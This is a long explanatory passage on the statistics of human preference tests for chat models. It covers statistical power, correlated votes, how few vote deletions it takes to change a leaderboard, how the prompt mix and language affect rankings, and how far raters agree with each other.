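The number of votes needed depends mostly on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For two closely matched models and n independent decisive votes, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points at 100 votes and 1.6 at 1,000.

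Testers usually report a difference when the measured win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which would happen by chance in 5% of tests between two equal models. For a test to detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% *power*), the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. With n decisive votes, the standard error is 0.5/√n, so detecting a true win rate that differs from 50% by d takes n = (1.40/d)² votes. Halving d therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 785 decisive votes, and telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900.

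| True win rate | Gap in points | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 100 | 134 |
| 57% | 50 | 385 | 515 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 50.3% | 2 | 237,000 | 317,000 |

Confirming a two-point lead like Fable 5's would take about 237,000 decisive votes between the two models. Their combined total against all opponents was fewer than 100,000 votes.

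Ties raise the totals. If 35% of raters call a tie, the tester has to collect about 1,200 votes to get 785 decisive ones.

Small tests often miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 200 decisive votes, a model whose true win rate is 55% would pass the significance test in about 29% of attempts. To pass, it would have to win about 57% or more of the votes, so every successful test would exaggerate its lead. If developers publish only their successful small tests, the published win rates will be too high even if every vote is reported correctly.

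Llama 2-Chat's narrow win over ChatGPT in Meta's human evaluation is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The panel gave about 2,860 votes that weren't ties, which gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points if the votes were independent. But changing the system prompt moved the result by far more than that, so testing a few more system prompts would have improved the comparison more than collecting thousands of extra votes.

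*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the 90% standard to public data on pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. In half of the pairs, the stronger model won at least 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that. But in 17.6% of the pairs, the win rate was within ten percentage points of even, where Lee's formula requires more than 260 votes, and often far more. Lee concludes that most comparisons need many more votes than testers usually collect, but his figures suggest a narrower conclusion, since most of these pairs were easy to separate. Models of similar strength are hard to separate, and they make up most of the pairs at the top of a ranking.

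Lee also considers whether testers could use fewer votes by focusing on the most informative types of prompt. He proves that, in the worst case, this does not help much when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many types, as it mostly is on Arena. It can help when a few types account for most of the difference, although testers must use some votes to find those types.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal. If 100 raters split 54 to 46, the margin of error is nearly ten points either way, so the true win rate could be 45% or 63%. A developer who wants to claim that a cheaper model is "as good as" an expensive one needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that customers would care about.

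### When votes aren't independent

All of these numbers hold only if the votes are independent. Ten votes from one person provide less information than one vote from each of ten people, because someone who dislikes long answers will tend to dislike them every time. To account for this, statisticians estimate that the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With ten votes per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 785 votes become about 1,490 and the 4,900 become about 9,300.

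Repeated votes on one prompt cause the same problem. Suppose 50 raters judge the same two answers to each of 20 prompts. The tester has 1,000 votes and knows quite accurately which answer won on each prompt, but has seen each model handle only 20 requests. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same prompt, the factor is 10.8, so the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. Adding raters would barely help, so the tester needs more prompts.

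Arena has an advantage here because visitors bring their own requests. Its 2024 paper reports 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. A group of enthusiasts could still have cast a large share of the votes, in which case a factor based on the average would be too small.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the variance of Arena votes was 1.71 times what independent votes would give in the 2024 log, and 1.13 times in a smaller 2025 release. Taken at face value, the first figure raises the number of votes needed from 785 to about 1,340. Some of the extra variance may come from the Bradley–Terry model fitting certain pairs badly rather than from repeated voting.

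A tester who knows which rater cast each vote can handle the problem by bootstrapping people instead of votes. Each draw takes a person with all of their votes, so the margin of error reflects the number of people. The same method works for prompts.

### Rankings that hang on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes someone would have to delete to change the model in first place. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two (0.003%) was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

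In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost, once to the model in 43rd place and once to the model in 45th. Upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry fit adjusts scores according to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win counts 0.1 toward raising its score and a loss counts 0.9 toward lowering it, so one upset cancels nine expected wins. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the senior author, who suggests that such voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

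The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores without them. Refitting confirms that the reported changes are real, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

Most other rankings were only slightly less sensitive. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes in Arena's ranking for images and 61 of 24,469 in its ranking for web search. The exception was MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, where it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is less sensitive because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions.

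Expert raters can't fully explain why the MT-Bench ranking was harder to change. When a language model judged the answers instead of people, changing the leader still required removing 1.7% of the votes, a far larger share than in any of the crowdsourced rankings. MT-Bench compared only six models, so there was less crowding at the top, and Huang and colleagues found that models with close scores swap places most easily. They also ran the test on professional basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Careless voting can't explain that result, and the simplest explanation is that the best two teams were nearly level.

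Choosing the worst possible votes to delete is also very different from random error. There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick two votes out of 57,477. Some other pairs would probably have changed the leader too, but deleting two votes at random would almost always have left it unchanged. Mis-clicks affect every model and largely cancel out. Ordinary sampling error already moves the results by much more than two votes. In 5,000 decisive votes between equal models, chance alone can easily give one of them 70 more wins than expected. The two GPT-4 models were already tied within the margins of error.

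A ranking can be statistically secure and still fail the deletion test. If X beats Y in 510,000 of a million independent votes, the margin of error is a tenth of a percentage point, and X is certainly ahead. Yet deleting 20,000 of X's winning votes, or 2% of the total, would erase the lead. Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't raise the percentage that must be deleted, which depends on the size of the lead. The test is therefore better at showing that a lead is small than that it is uncertain.

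It is still worth running, because errors on a public website aren't always random, and a small lead gives little protection against a group of voters with an agenda or a filter that removes the wrong people. Margins of error don't rule out this kind of fragility. Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which the bootstrap intervals put one model alone in first place, but it lost that position after a small set of deletions.

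*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the test from deleting votes to adding and reversing them. Three reversals, five deletions or nine additions were enough to change the leader in the same set of 57,477 Arena votes. A reversal has the largest effect because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

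Their method found five deletions, compared with two for Huang and colleagues' method. The gap is much larger on Arena's web-development votes, at 179 deletions against 18. Both methods use shortcuts instead of an exhaustive search, so each number is only an upper limit on the deletions needed to change the ranking. A high number therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is safe.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter standard, which required the lower-ranked model to finish ahead with no overlap between the two models' intervals. Meeting it took about 13 times as many vote changes on average, but changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough in several rankings. When the researchers changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. This result is more relevant to an honest platform. Removing a model and all its votes could cause broader reordering, which matters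 because platforms retire old models.

### When to compare two models directly

Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often one chat model should beat another can be predicted from their results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the prediction fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The direct votes correspond to a rating gap of 105 points, and the indirect ones to a gap of 73. Sampling error with that many votes is only about one percentage point, well below the 4.4-point difference between the two percentages.

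To measure the pattern, the researchers let the score gap have a larger effect when two models are related. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 times for other models from one lab. These multipliers apply to the log odds, so a multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

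A plausible reason is that related models share most of their habits. A rater who loves bullet points may choose a model that uses them over a better one that doesn't, and such tastes push results between unrelated models towards an even split. Two versions of one model probably use bullet points equally often, so other differences decide the vote. The data fit this explanation, since pairs with more similar wording had more decisive votes. They also had more ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% between unrelated models. But the researchers couldn't establish the cause from votes that Arena had collected for another purpose.

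The size of the effect is also uncertain, more so than its direction. The version figure of 1.37 is based on 17 pairs of models, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.76. It falls to 1.19 if ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena. The smaller 2025 release gave 1.24, with a much wider interval.

The error hardly affects the overall ranking. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, for which the prediction held almost exactly. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relationships, no model moved by more than 8 points or three places, and no two models from the same family swapped order.

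A difference of scores is therefore a reasonable guide for someone choosing among dozens of models from different companies, most of which have rarely been compared directly, but a poorer one for a developer comparing a new version with the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off however many votes there were, because the error came from the formula rather than chance. Direct votes reach that accuracy at around 400 and are more accurate beyond that.

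Direct votes are also more efficient when only one pair matters. If X and Y are each compared with a third model of similar strength instead, the errors in the two results add up, so about four of these votes give as much information about X against Y as one direct vote. Votes involving the third model help rank the whole field, but a developer deciding whether to release an update doesn't need that ranking.

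Suppose the developer wants to know whether the update wins 52% of decisive votes against the old version. No number of votes against other models can answer this, because the indirect estimate's 2.5-point error is larger than the two-point difference from 50%. About 4,900 independent, decisive votes directly comparing the two versions can. If 44% of raters call a tie, the developer will need about 8,750 votes in total.

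## How the choice of prompts changes the winner

A developer who collects 4,900 votes on an update has to collect them on some set of prompts, and a different set could name a different winner. An overall win rate is an average of the win rates on each type of prompt, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If coding makes up a share w of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

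0.60 × w + 0.45 × (1 − w)

When 30% of the prompts are about coding, model A gets 49.5% of the votes and loses to model B. When half are, A gets 52.5% and wins. The result flips when coding prompts reach one third of the total, although the models and raters stay the same.

Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of coding prompts raises A's win rate by 1.5 percentage points, or about 10 points on Arena's scale. In early September 2026, the first-place model in Arena's text ranking led the second by two points, so a fairly small change in what visitors ask could reorder models like these. But if A won on both types of prompt, it would win with any mix of them.

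### The same models on two sets of prompts

Geng and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Koala* (2023), which introduced the Berkeley chat model of that name. About 100 crowd workers compared Koala with Stanford's Alpaca on two sets of 180 prompts each. One was Alpaca's test set, which resembled Alpaca's training instructions. The other consisted of real requests that users had posted online.

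On Alpaca's prompts, the two models did about equally well. On the real requests, raters preferred Koala in nearly half of the comparisons, preferred Alpaca in about 30%, and called a tie in about a fifth. A developer could have reported that the models were equal or that Koala clearly won, depending on which set of prompts it used.

Koala's training data included conversations that users had shared, which were closer to the second set. Geng and colleagues pointed this out, and they had removed test prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data. This filter catches copied wording, but a model can still benefit from training on similar requests. Each test set therefore favored one of the models. The real requests were probably the better guide to how people would use a chat model, though the researchers had left out coding and non-English prompts because their raters couldn't judge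 the answers reliably.

Both models started from LLaMA, so the choice of prompts can affect a comparison of training methods even when the models share a base. The effect may be smaller for closely related models. When Bakshi and colleagues sorted Arena prompts into 20 topics, they found that related models tended to do unusually well or badly on the same topics, and the pattern was strongest for versions of the same model. Changing the prompt mix should therefore matter less when comparing an update with its predecessor than when comparing models from different companies, unless the update changed how the model handles one type of request.

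### Who supplies the questions on an open site

A diverse set of prompts can still overrepresent some topics. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes the platform's crowdsourced questions as sufficiently diverse and able to distinguish between models, but about 30% of the prompts in a later sample concerned programming and software. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Defines "Best"?* by sorting the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 400 narrow topics and then into broader groups. They attribute the share to the large number of developers and AI practitioners among Arena's visitors.

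The exact share depends on who classifies the prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which introduced the same collection of votes, puts coding at 26% of recent prompts, creative writing at 12% and mathematics at 7%. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, and the rest covered over 100 languages.

People's jobs also affect what they ask. Scale Labs matched 108,176 prompts from battles on Scale's competing platform to the job titles on users' résumés and found that different professions used chat models differently. If an open site becomes popular in a new profession or country, its mix of prompts will therefore change, and its top-ranked model may change too, even if the models stay the same.

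The categories can change too. Arena uses a language model to label prompts, and in 2025 it replaced the labeler. LMArena tested both labelers against the judgments of four larger models. Based on the error rates it reports, for every 100 prompts that truly tested instruction-following, the old labeler would have put about 157 in that category and the new one about 79. Someone comparing the category's share before and after the switch could easily mistake the change of labeler for a drop in visitors' interest in detailed instructions.

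Models also respond to earlier turns in a conversation, so a ranking that includes follow-up requests can differ from one based only on opening requests. In Arena's 2025 design, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and the site passed the winning answer to two newly drawn models. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini scores fell less when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model.

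### Models that change places

Arena publishes separate rankings for several types of prompt. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes seven criteria for scoring prompts, such as specificity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving. Arena counts a prompt as hard if it meets at least six. When the category opened, The Information reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Command R+ and Llama 3 fell on hard prompts, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus held their scores.

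About a third of Arena's prompts now count as hard, for example one from an aquarium owner with an algae problem. In November 2025 the platform added a narrower category for prompts that an expert would likely write. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model places about 5.5% of prompts in this category based on the prompt alone, and nobody checks whether the person asking is an expert.

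LMArena also sorted prompts by occupation. Claude models led in software and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. To find the best generalist, LMArena recalculated the scores so that each of the eight largest occupational fields counted equally. The table compares this ranking with the expert ranking.

| Model | Eight fields weighted equally | Expert prompts only |
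|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st (1450±5) | 4th (1465±12) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2nd (1445±7) | 2nd (1484±17) |
| o3 | 3rd (1441±5) | 10th (1444±12) |
| GPT-5, high | 4th (1440±7) | 6th (1461±17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 5th (1439±11) | 1st (1501±26) |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 | 7th (1436±14) | below 30th |

Only the gaps between scores in the same column are meaningful. Sonnet 4.5 was 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first column, a gap too small to show which model was preferred, and 36 points ahead in the second, which is more than the combined margin of error. So the change in the top model is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

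LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* shows a larger reversal in data from December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so Grok would win just over half the time. On expert prompts, Opus led by 1545 to 1440, so it would win about 65% of the time. For someone whose requests were half general and half expert, Opus would win about 57% of the time. This is an extreme case, because Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason before answering and a loss of 9 points for those that don't.

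The expert category is small, so random error could have spread out its scores and created some of these differences. To check, LMArena drew 20 random samples of ordinary votes, each the same size as the expert set. The top 30 models spanned an average of 56 points in those samples, compared with 66 in samples of hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. Because the number of votes was the same, the wider range must come from the expert prompts or the people who write them.

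Small categories need their own margins of error, because a model that ranks third in one category and eighth in another may have dropped only because the second category has fewer votes. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates these margins for ten categories of Arena prompt and finds that models' relative performance does vary between them.

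### A ranking for every prompt

Very narrow categories of prompts get too few votes to rank models reliably. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect close to a million votes in total.

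They instead predict the ranking from the text of the prompt. They took a small language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every chat model. They then trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes so that its scores for each prompt predicted which answer the visitor chose. The model's input is the prompt alone, without the answers. Votes on SQL prompts can also improve its predictions for similar coding prompts, so it can work with few votes on any one topic.

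The researchers tested the method on 41,507 votes kept out of training. A single overall ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the prompt-specific rankings improved on it by several times that margin. This is good evidence that differences between prompts are real, because a method that had only fit noise in its training votes would have predicted new ones poorly.

The prompt-specific rankings placed o1-mini well ahead of GPT-4o on arithmetic but well behind it on suspenseful horror stories. On some creative tasks, they placed the more expensive o1 roughly level with GPT-4o-mini. These rankings are predictions, and the narrowest topics may have very few actual votes to check them against.

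Frick and colleagues also built a *router*, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four versions in Arena as if each were a chat model. All four beat the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206. The top version led it by 25 points, which is a win rate of only about 54%, and the researchers think this version's unusually high score was partly luck. Choosing a different model for each prompt helped most where one model would have done badly. When each entry was judged by its weakest category, the best router led the best single model by 51 points.

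The result also held outside Arena. On LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest router scored higher than any single model it could choose from. One of Frick's coauthors, Angelopoulos, is now Arena's chief executive and has an interest in showing that Arena's votes are useful, but it is harder to attribute a score on someone else's test to that interest.

### Greetings, repeats and trick questions

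Some prompts reveal very little about the models. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 simple greetings, such as "hi there". Visitors still chose a winner 79% of the time, compared with about 73% across all prompts. The researchers suggest that many of these choices were arbitrary and added noise.

Arbitrary votes would pull win rates towards 50% without favoring any particular model, but a shared taste for cheerful greetings would favor models that write them. The effect would be small. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, and 2.1% of the prompts were some form of "hi". A model that won 60% of those votes instead of 50% would gain about 1.5 rating points overall. Arena removes duplicate greetings before it calculates scores, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, lists this step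 among the platform's safeguards.

Visitors also like to repeat questions known to defeat chat models. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times in the votes that Jung and colleagues studied. Arena found that such questions surge when a new model appears, as in August 2024 after an update to GPT-4o. A new model therefore faces an unusually large share of trick questions in its first weeks. A famous question also becomes a worse test over time, because its answer spreads across the web and may end up in training data.

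Other repeats come from one person sending the same prompt to several pairs of models. This is useful because it tests more models on the same request, but the votes aren't independent. Arena's analysis is inconsistent about how common repeats are. It gives 65% in one place as the share of prompts that someone had already sent, and in another as the share that were unique. The second reading fits better with its statement that removing same-day repeats by the same user raises the unique share from 65% to 80%.

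By Arena's measure, fewer than 1% of each day's prompts appear in widely used benchmarks, so a model that has memorized those benchmarks gains little on Arena. But Arena also found that about a quarter of each day's prompts resemble earlier ones, which could help a developer that trains on old Arena conversations.

### Does each language need its own ranking?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's single ranking hides groups whose preferences are internally consistent but conflict with one another, and that these groups differ mainly by language. They analyzed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from the 2025 collection, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 others to votes grouped by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these.

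The overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of the votes. Rankings for single languages predicted votes in those languages much more confidently, and their scores were far more spread out (by two orders of magnitude, according to the abstract). Much of the evidence doesn't separate conflicting preferences from chance, but if these differences reflected real preferences, a single ranking would be a poor guide for most people who don't write in English.

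Moondra and colleagues treat two votes as canceling out if they pick opposite winners from the same pair of models. They report that nearly two-thirds of decisive votes cancel in the abstract, but give the figure as 72.28% in the body. Neither figure shows that groups disagree. If every rater had the same 55% chance of choosing A over B, A would win by about 55 votes to 45, and the 45 votes for B would cancel 45 of A's, so 90% of the votes would cancel. A canceled share of 72% corresponds to a typical result of 64 to 36, which is fairly one-sided for two Arena models.

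The lack of confident predictions may also reflect how close the models are. On Arena's scale, a model needs a 147-point lead to have a 70% chance of winning. Many pairs are closer than that, and an accurate ranking shouldn't give confident predictions for them. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that Arena often pairs models of similar strength, but note that this wouldn't explain differences between languages.

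The paper also calls the top 50 models on Arena's website "statistically indistinguishable" because only 50 points separate first from fiftieth, which it converts to a 53% win rate. Arena's formula gives 57%. The paper's conversion table uses powers of e (about 2.718) where Arena's scale uses powers of 10, although the paper itself says elsewhere that 400 points means odds of ten to one. About 385 decisive votes can distinguish a 57% win rate from an even split.

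The paper's main evidence is the wide spread of scores within languages, but small groups produce wide spreads by chance. Moondra and colleagues included any group with at least 50 votes. In a group of 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears about twice on average. If every vote were a coin toss, a model that appeared twice would win both or lose both half the time. The Bradley–Terry fit sets no upper limit on the score of a model that always wins, so two votes can give a model an enormous lead.

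The reported size of the effect suggests that this happened. If the overall spread were only 200 points, a spread a hundred times wider would be 20,000 points. That implies odds of more than a billion billion to one, whether the formula uses e or 10, and the data contain far too few votes to support such odds.

A comparison with random groups could show how much of the spread is noise. Two of the paper's charts include random groups, whose scores are less spread out than the language groups' scores. But the paper doesn't state how many votes the random groups contain. If they are larger than the language groups, their scores would be less spread out even if language made no difference. The groups based on task alone are large, because there are only ten tasks, and their scores also have a narrow spread. LMArena avoided this problem in its test of expert prompts by using samples of the same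 size.

The predictions have a related weakness, because Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With about as many adjustable scores as votes, a ranking can reproduce a small group's results almost perfectly and still predict the next 50 votes poorly. Frick and colleagues' test on new votes is much stronger evidence that a single ranking is incomplete, though it concerns prompts in general rather than language.

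As a solution, the paper proposes a small set of rankings instead of one. Five rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. But if one ranking puts A far above B and another does the reverse, together they cover every vote on that pair. Five random orders with huge gaps between the models would cover about 97% of votes, since the chance that all five rank the loser above the winner is 1 in 32. The high coverage therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

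Some of the individual reversals also look doubtful. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic group, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. It came out on 9 July 2025 and the data ends on 25 July, so it had just over two weeks to collect votes in those languages. In the paper's example for Italian creative writing, the ranking orders four models although nobody had compared the two winners with each other. The data also doesn't identify voters, so a few frequent visitors could decide the result for a rarely used language.

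Language probably does affect which model people prefer. Developers train models on different amounts of text in each language, and Llama 3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Meta's panel didn't extend beyond English. Moondra and colleagues identified a plausible problem but didn't show how large it is. To measure it, researchers could fit rankings to part of each language's votes, test them on the rest, and compare the results with those from random groups of votes of the same size. Until then, a reader choosing a model for Thai or Hungarian can look for direct votes in that language and check how many there are.

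### What a report should state about its prompts

A published win rate is hard to apply to anyone else's use of a model without the following information:

- where the prompts came from, who wrote them, and when;
- the share of each type of prompt and each language, and who or what assigned the labels;
- the win rate for each type, with the number of votes and a margin of error;
- how the testers treated greetings, repeated prompts and several votes by one person;
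- whether the prompts resemble either model's training data, including data of the same kind with different wording;
- whether the models answered opening requests only, or also continued conversations that other models had begun.

When a test reports win rates by prompt type, readers can replace the tester's weights with their own. Jung and colleagues built an interactive tool in which users select the kinds of prompt that matter to them, set their weights and see how the ranking changes. In a study, ten practitioners used it to consider which model would suit their needs. For two models, readers can do the calculation by hand. A programmer who uses a chat model for coding 80% of the time would expect to prefer model A from the opening example in 57% of comparisons, although A loses the overall vote on a site where coding makes up 30% of prompts.

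## How far raters agree, and what expertise changes

Raters often disagree even when they see the same prompt and the same two answers. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. It can look better than it is, because two people who voted by tossing coins would still agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

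A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two raters agree on 65 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.30.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two paid raters judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.304. When ties were counted as a third verdict, the same votes gave 47.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.189.

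Ties matter just as much in the human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the first part of each question, raters agreed 63% of the time when ties were counted and 81% when they were left out. Judging from the vote counts, two raters named opposite winners in about one comparison in eight, and in about one in four, one rater called a tie while the other picked a winner. Raters were instructed to use the tie button sparingly, so a panel without that instruction might have disagreed more often about whether there was a winner.

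The table gives agreement rates from several well-known tests, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT.

| Test | Who is compared | Agreement | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid raters with each other; with researchers | 72%; 73% | Excluded |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data; a separate group | 72.6%; 77.3% | Not given with the figures |
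| *Llama 2* | Three raters per pair | 0.37 to 0.55 (Gwet's AC2) | Middle of a seven-point scale |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | Expert raters, opening and follow-up questions | 63% and 67% | Counted as a verdict |
| Same votes | Same raters | 81% and 82% | Excluded |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Visitors with experts | 72.8% to 83.1% | Not given with the figures |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Two experts, on two pairs of models | 79.4% and 89.8% | Not given with the figures |
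| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two paid raters | 47.4% | Counted as a verdict |
| Same votes | Same raters | 65.1% | Excluded |

The InstructGPT agreement rates would be impressive if ties counted as a separate verdict, but fairly ordinary if ties were excluded. Ouyang and colleagues compare them with 73% agreement among researchers in the summary project, which suggests they excluded ties. A separate group of raters who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did, so screening didn't clearly increase agreement, although the two groups may have judged different answers.

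Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which has the same form as kappa (*Clarify User Expertise*, 2026). But AC2 gives partial credit when two raters choose nearby points on a scale, and it estimates chance agreement on the assumption that raters guess only occasionally, so an AC2 of 0.45 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.45. Agreement also depends on the models being compared. Meta's raters agreed least when the models were close, as with Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and most when one model was clearly better.

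Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, raters agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was less harmful. *HREF* (2024) compared each of four raters with the others and found agreement from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive.

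These figures are often used to judge whether a language model can replace human raters. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of decisive comparisons, while people agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4 could reach the higher figure without being the better judge, because any judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. As Zheng and colleagues explain, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

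### How Arena's visitors compare with experts

*Chatbot Arena* compares visitors' votes with those of two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley. The researchers sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, using a search engine to check facts. *Chatbot Arena* concludes from the agreement rates that the visitors' votes are of decent quality.

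The rates are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model in both pairings. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the visitors' votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Suppose both had voted for GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without considering which prompts it had handled well. They would have agreed on

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6%

of battles. The visitors and this expert actually agreed on 72.8%, which gives a kappa slightly below zero. The same calculation gives between 0.18 and 0.42 for the other three comparisons of visitors with experts. It assumes that the win rates count only decisive votes, so these values are approximate.

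The visitors clearly weren't voting at random, since random voters would have split evenly between the models. But the check provides little evidence that visitors and experts agree about which prompts the weaker model handled better. Battles between two closely matched models would have been a much harder test.

GPT-4-Turbo beat both Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo with visitors and experts alike, but its lead was larger with experts. Its 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13B with visitors corresponds to a 254-point lead on Arena's scale, while the two experts' votes imply leads of 370 and 329 points. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the visitors' votes imply a lead of 203 points and the experts' votes imply 269 and 370. According to the paper, visitors agreed less with experts than experts did with each other mainly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such mistakes narrowed GPT-4-Turbo's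 lead in these pairings, but they could reverse the order of two models if the less accurate one wrote more convincingly.

### Carelessness, error and taste

A careless rater votes without reading the answers properly. A rater who reads both and wants the more accurate one can still miss a wrong date. Two careful, well-informed raters may also disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one.

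Attention checks and filters can reduce carelessness, while time, expertise and a search engine can reduce error. Test designers shouldn't try to remove differences in taste, because people's tastes are part of what a preference test measures.

Zheng and colleagues collected some evidence on how often raters disagree because of taste, error or carelessness. When a rater's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the software showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they wanted to change their vote. In about 41% of cases, then, they accepted GPT-4's view as reasonable but kept their own, which looks like a difference in taste. The votes they wanted to change look more like error or carelessness, although some of these raters may have given in to a fluent argument.

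Removing careless raters doesn't produce agreement on its own. The raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had all passed two attention checks. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) recruited four motivated computer science students and gave them unlimited time. They rated the organization, reasoning, writing style and other qualities of answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two raters, never exceeded 0.27 and was below zero in five of 20 cases. The students rated each quality separately instead of voting for an overall winner, but narrower questions would normally make agreement easier.

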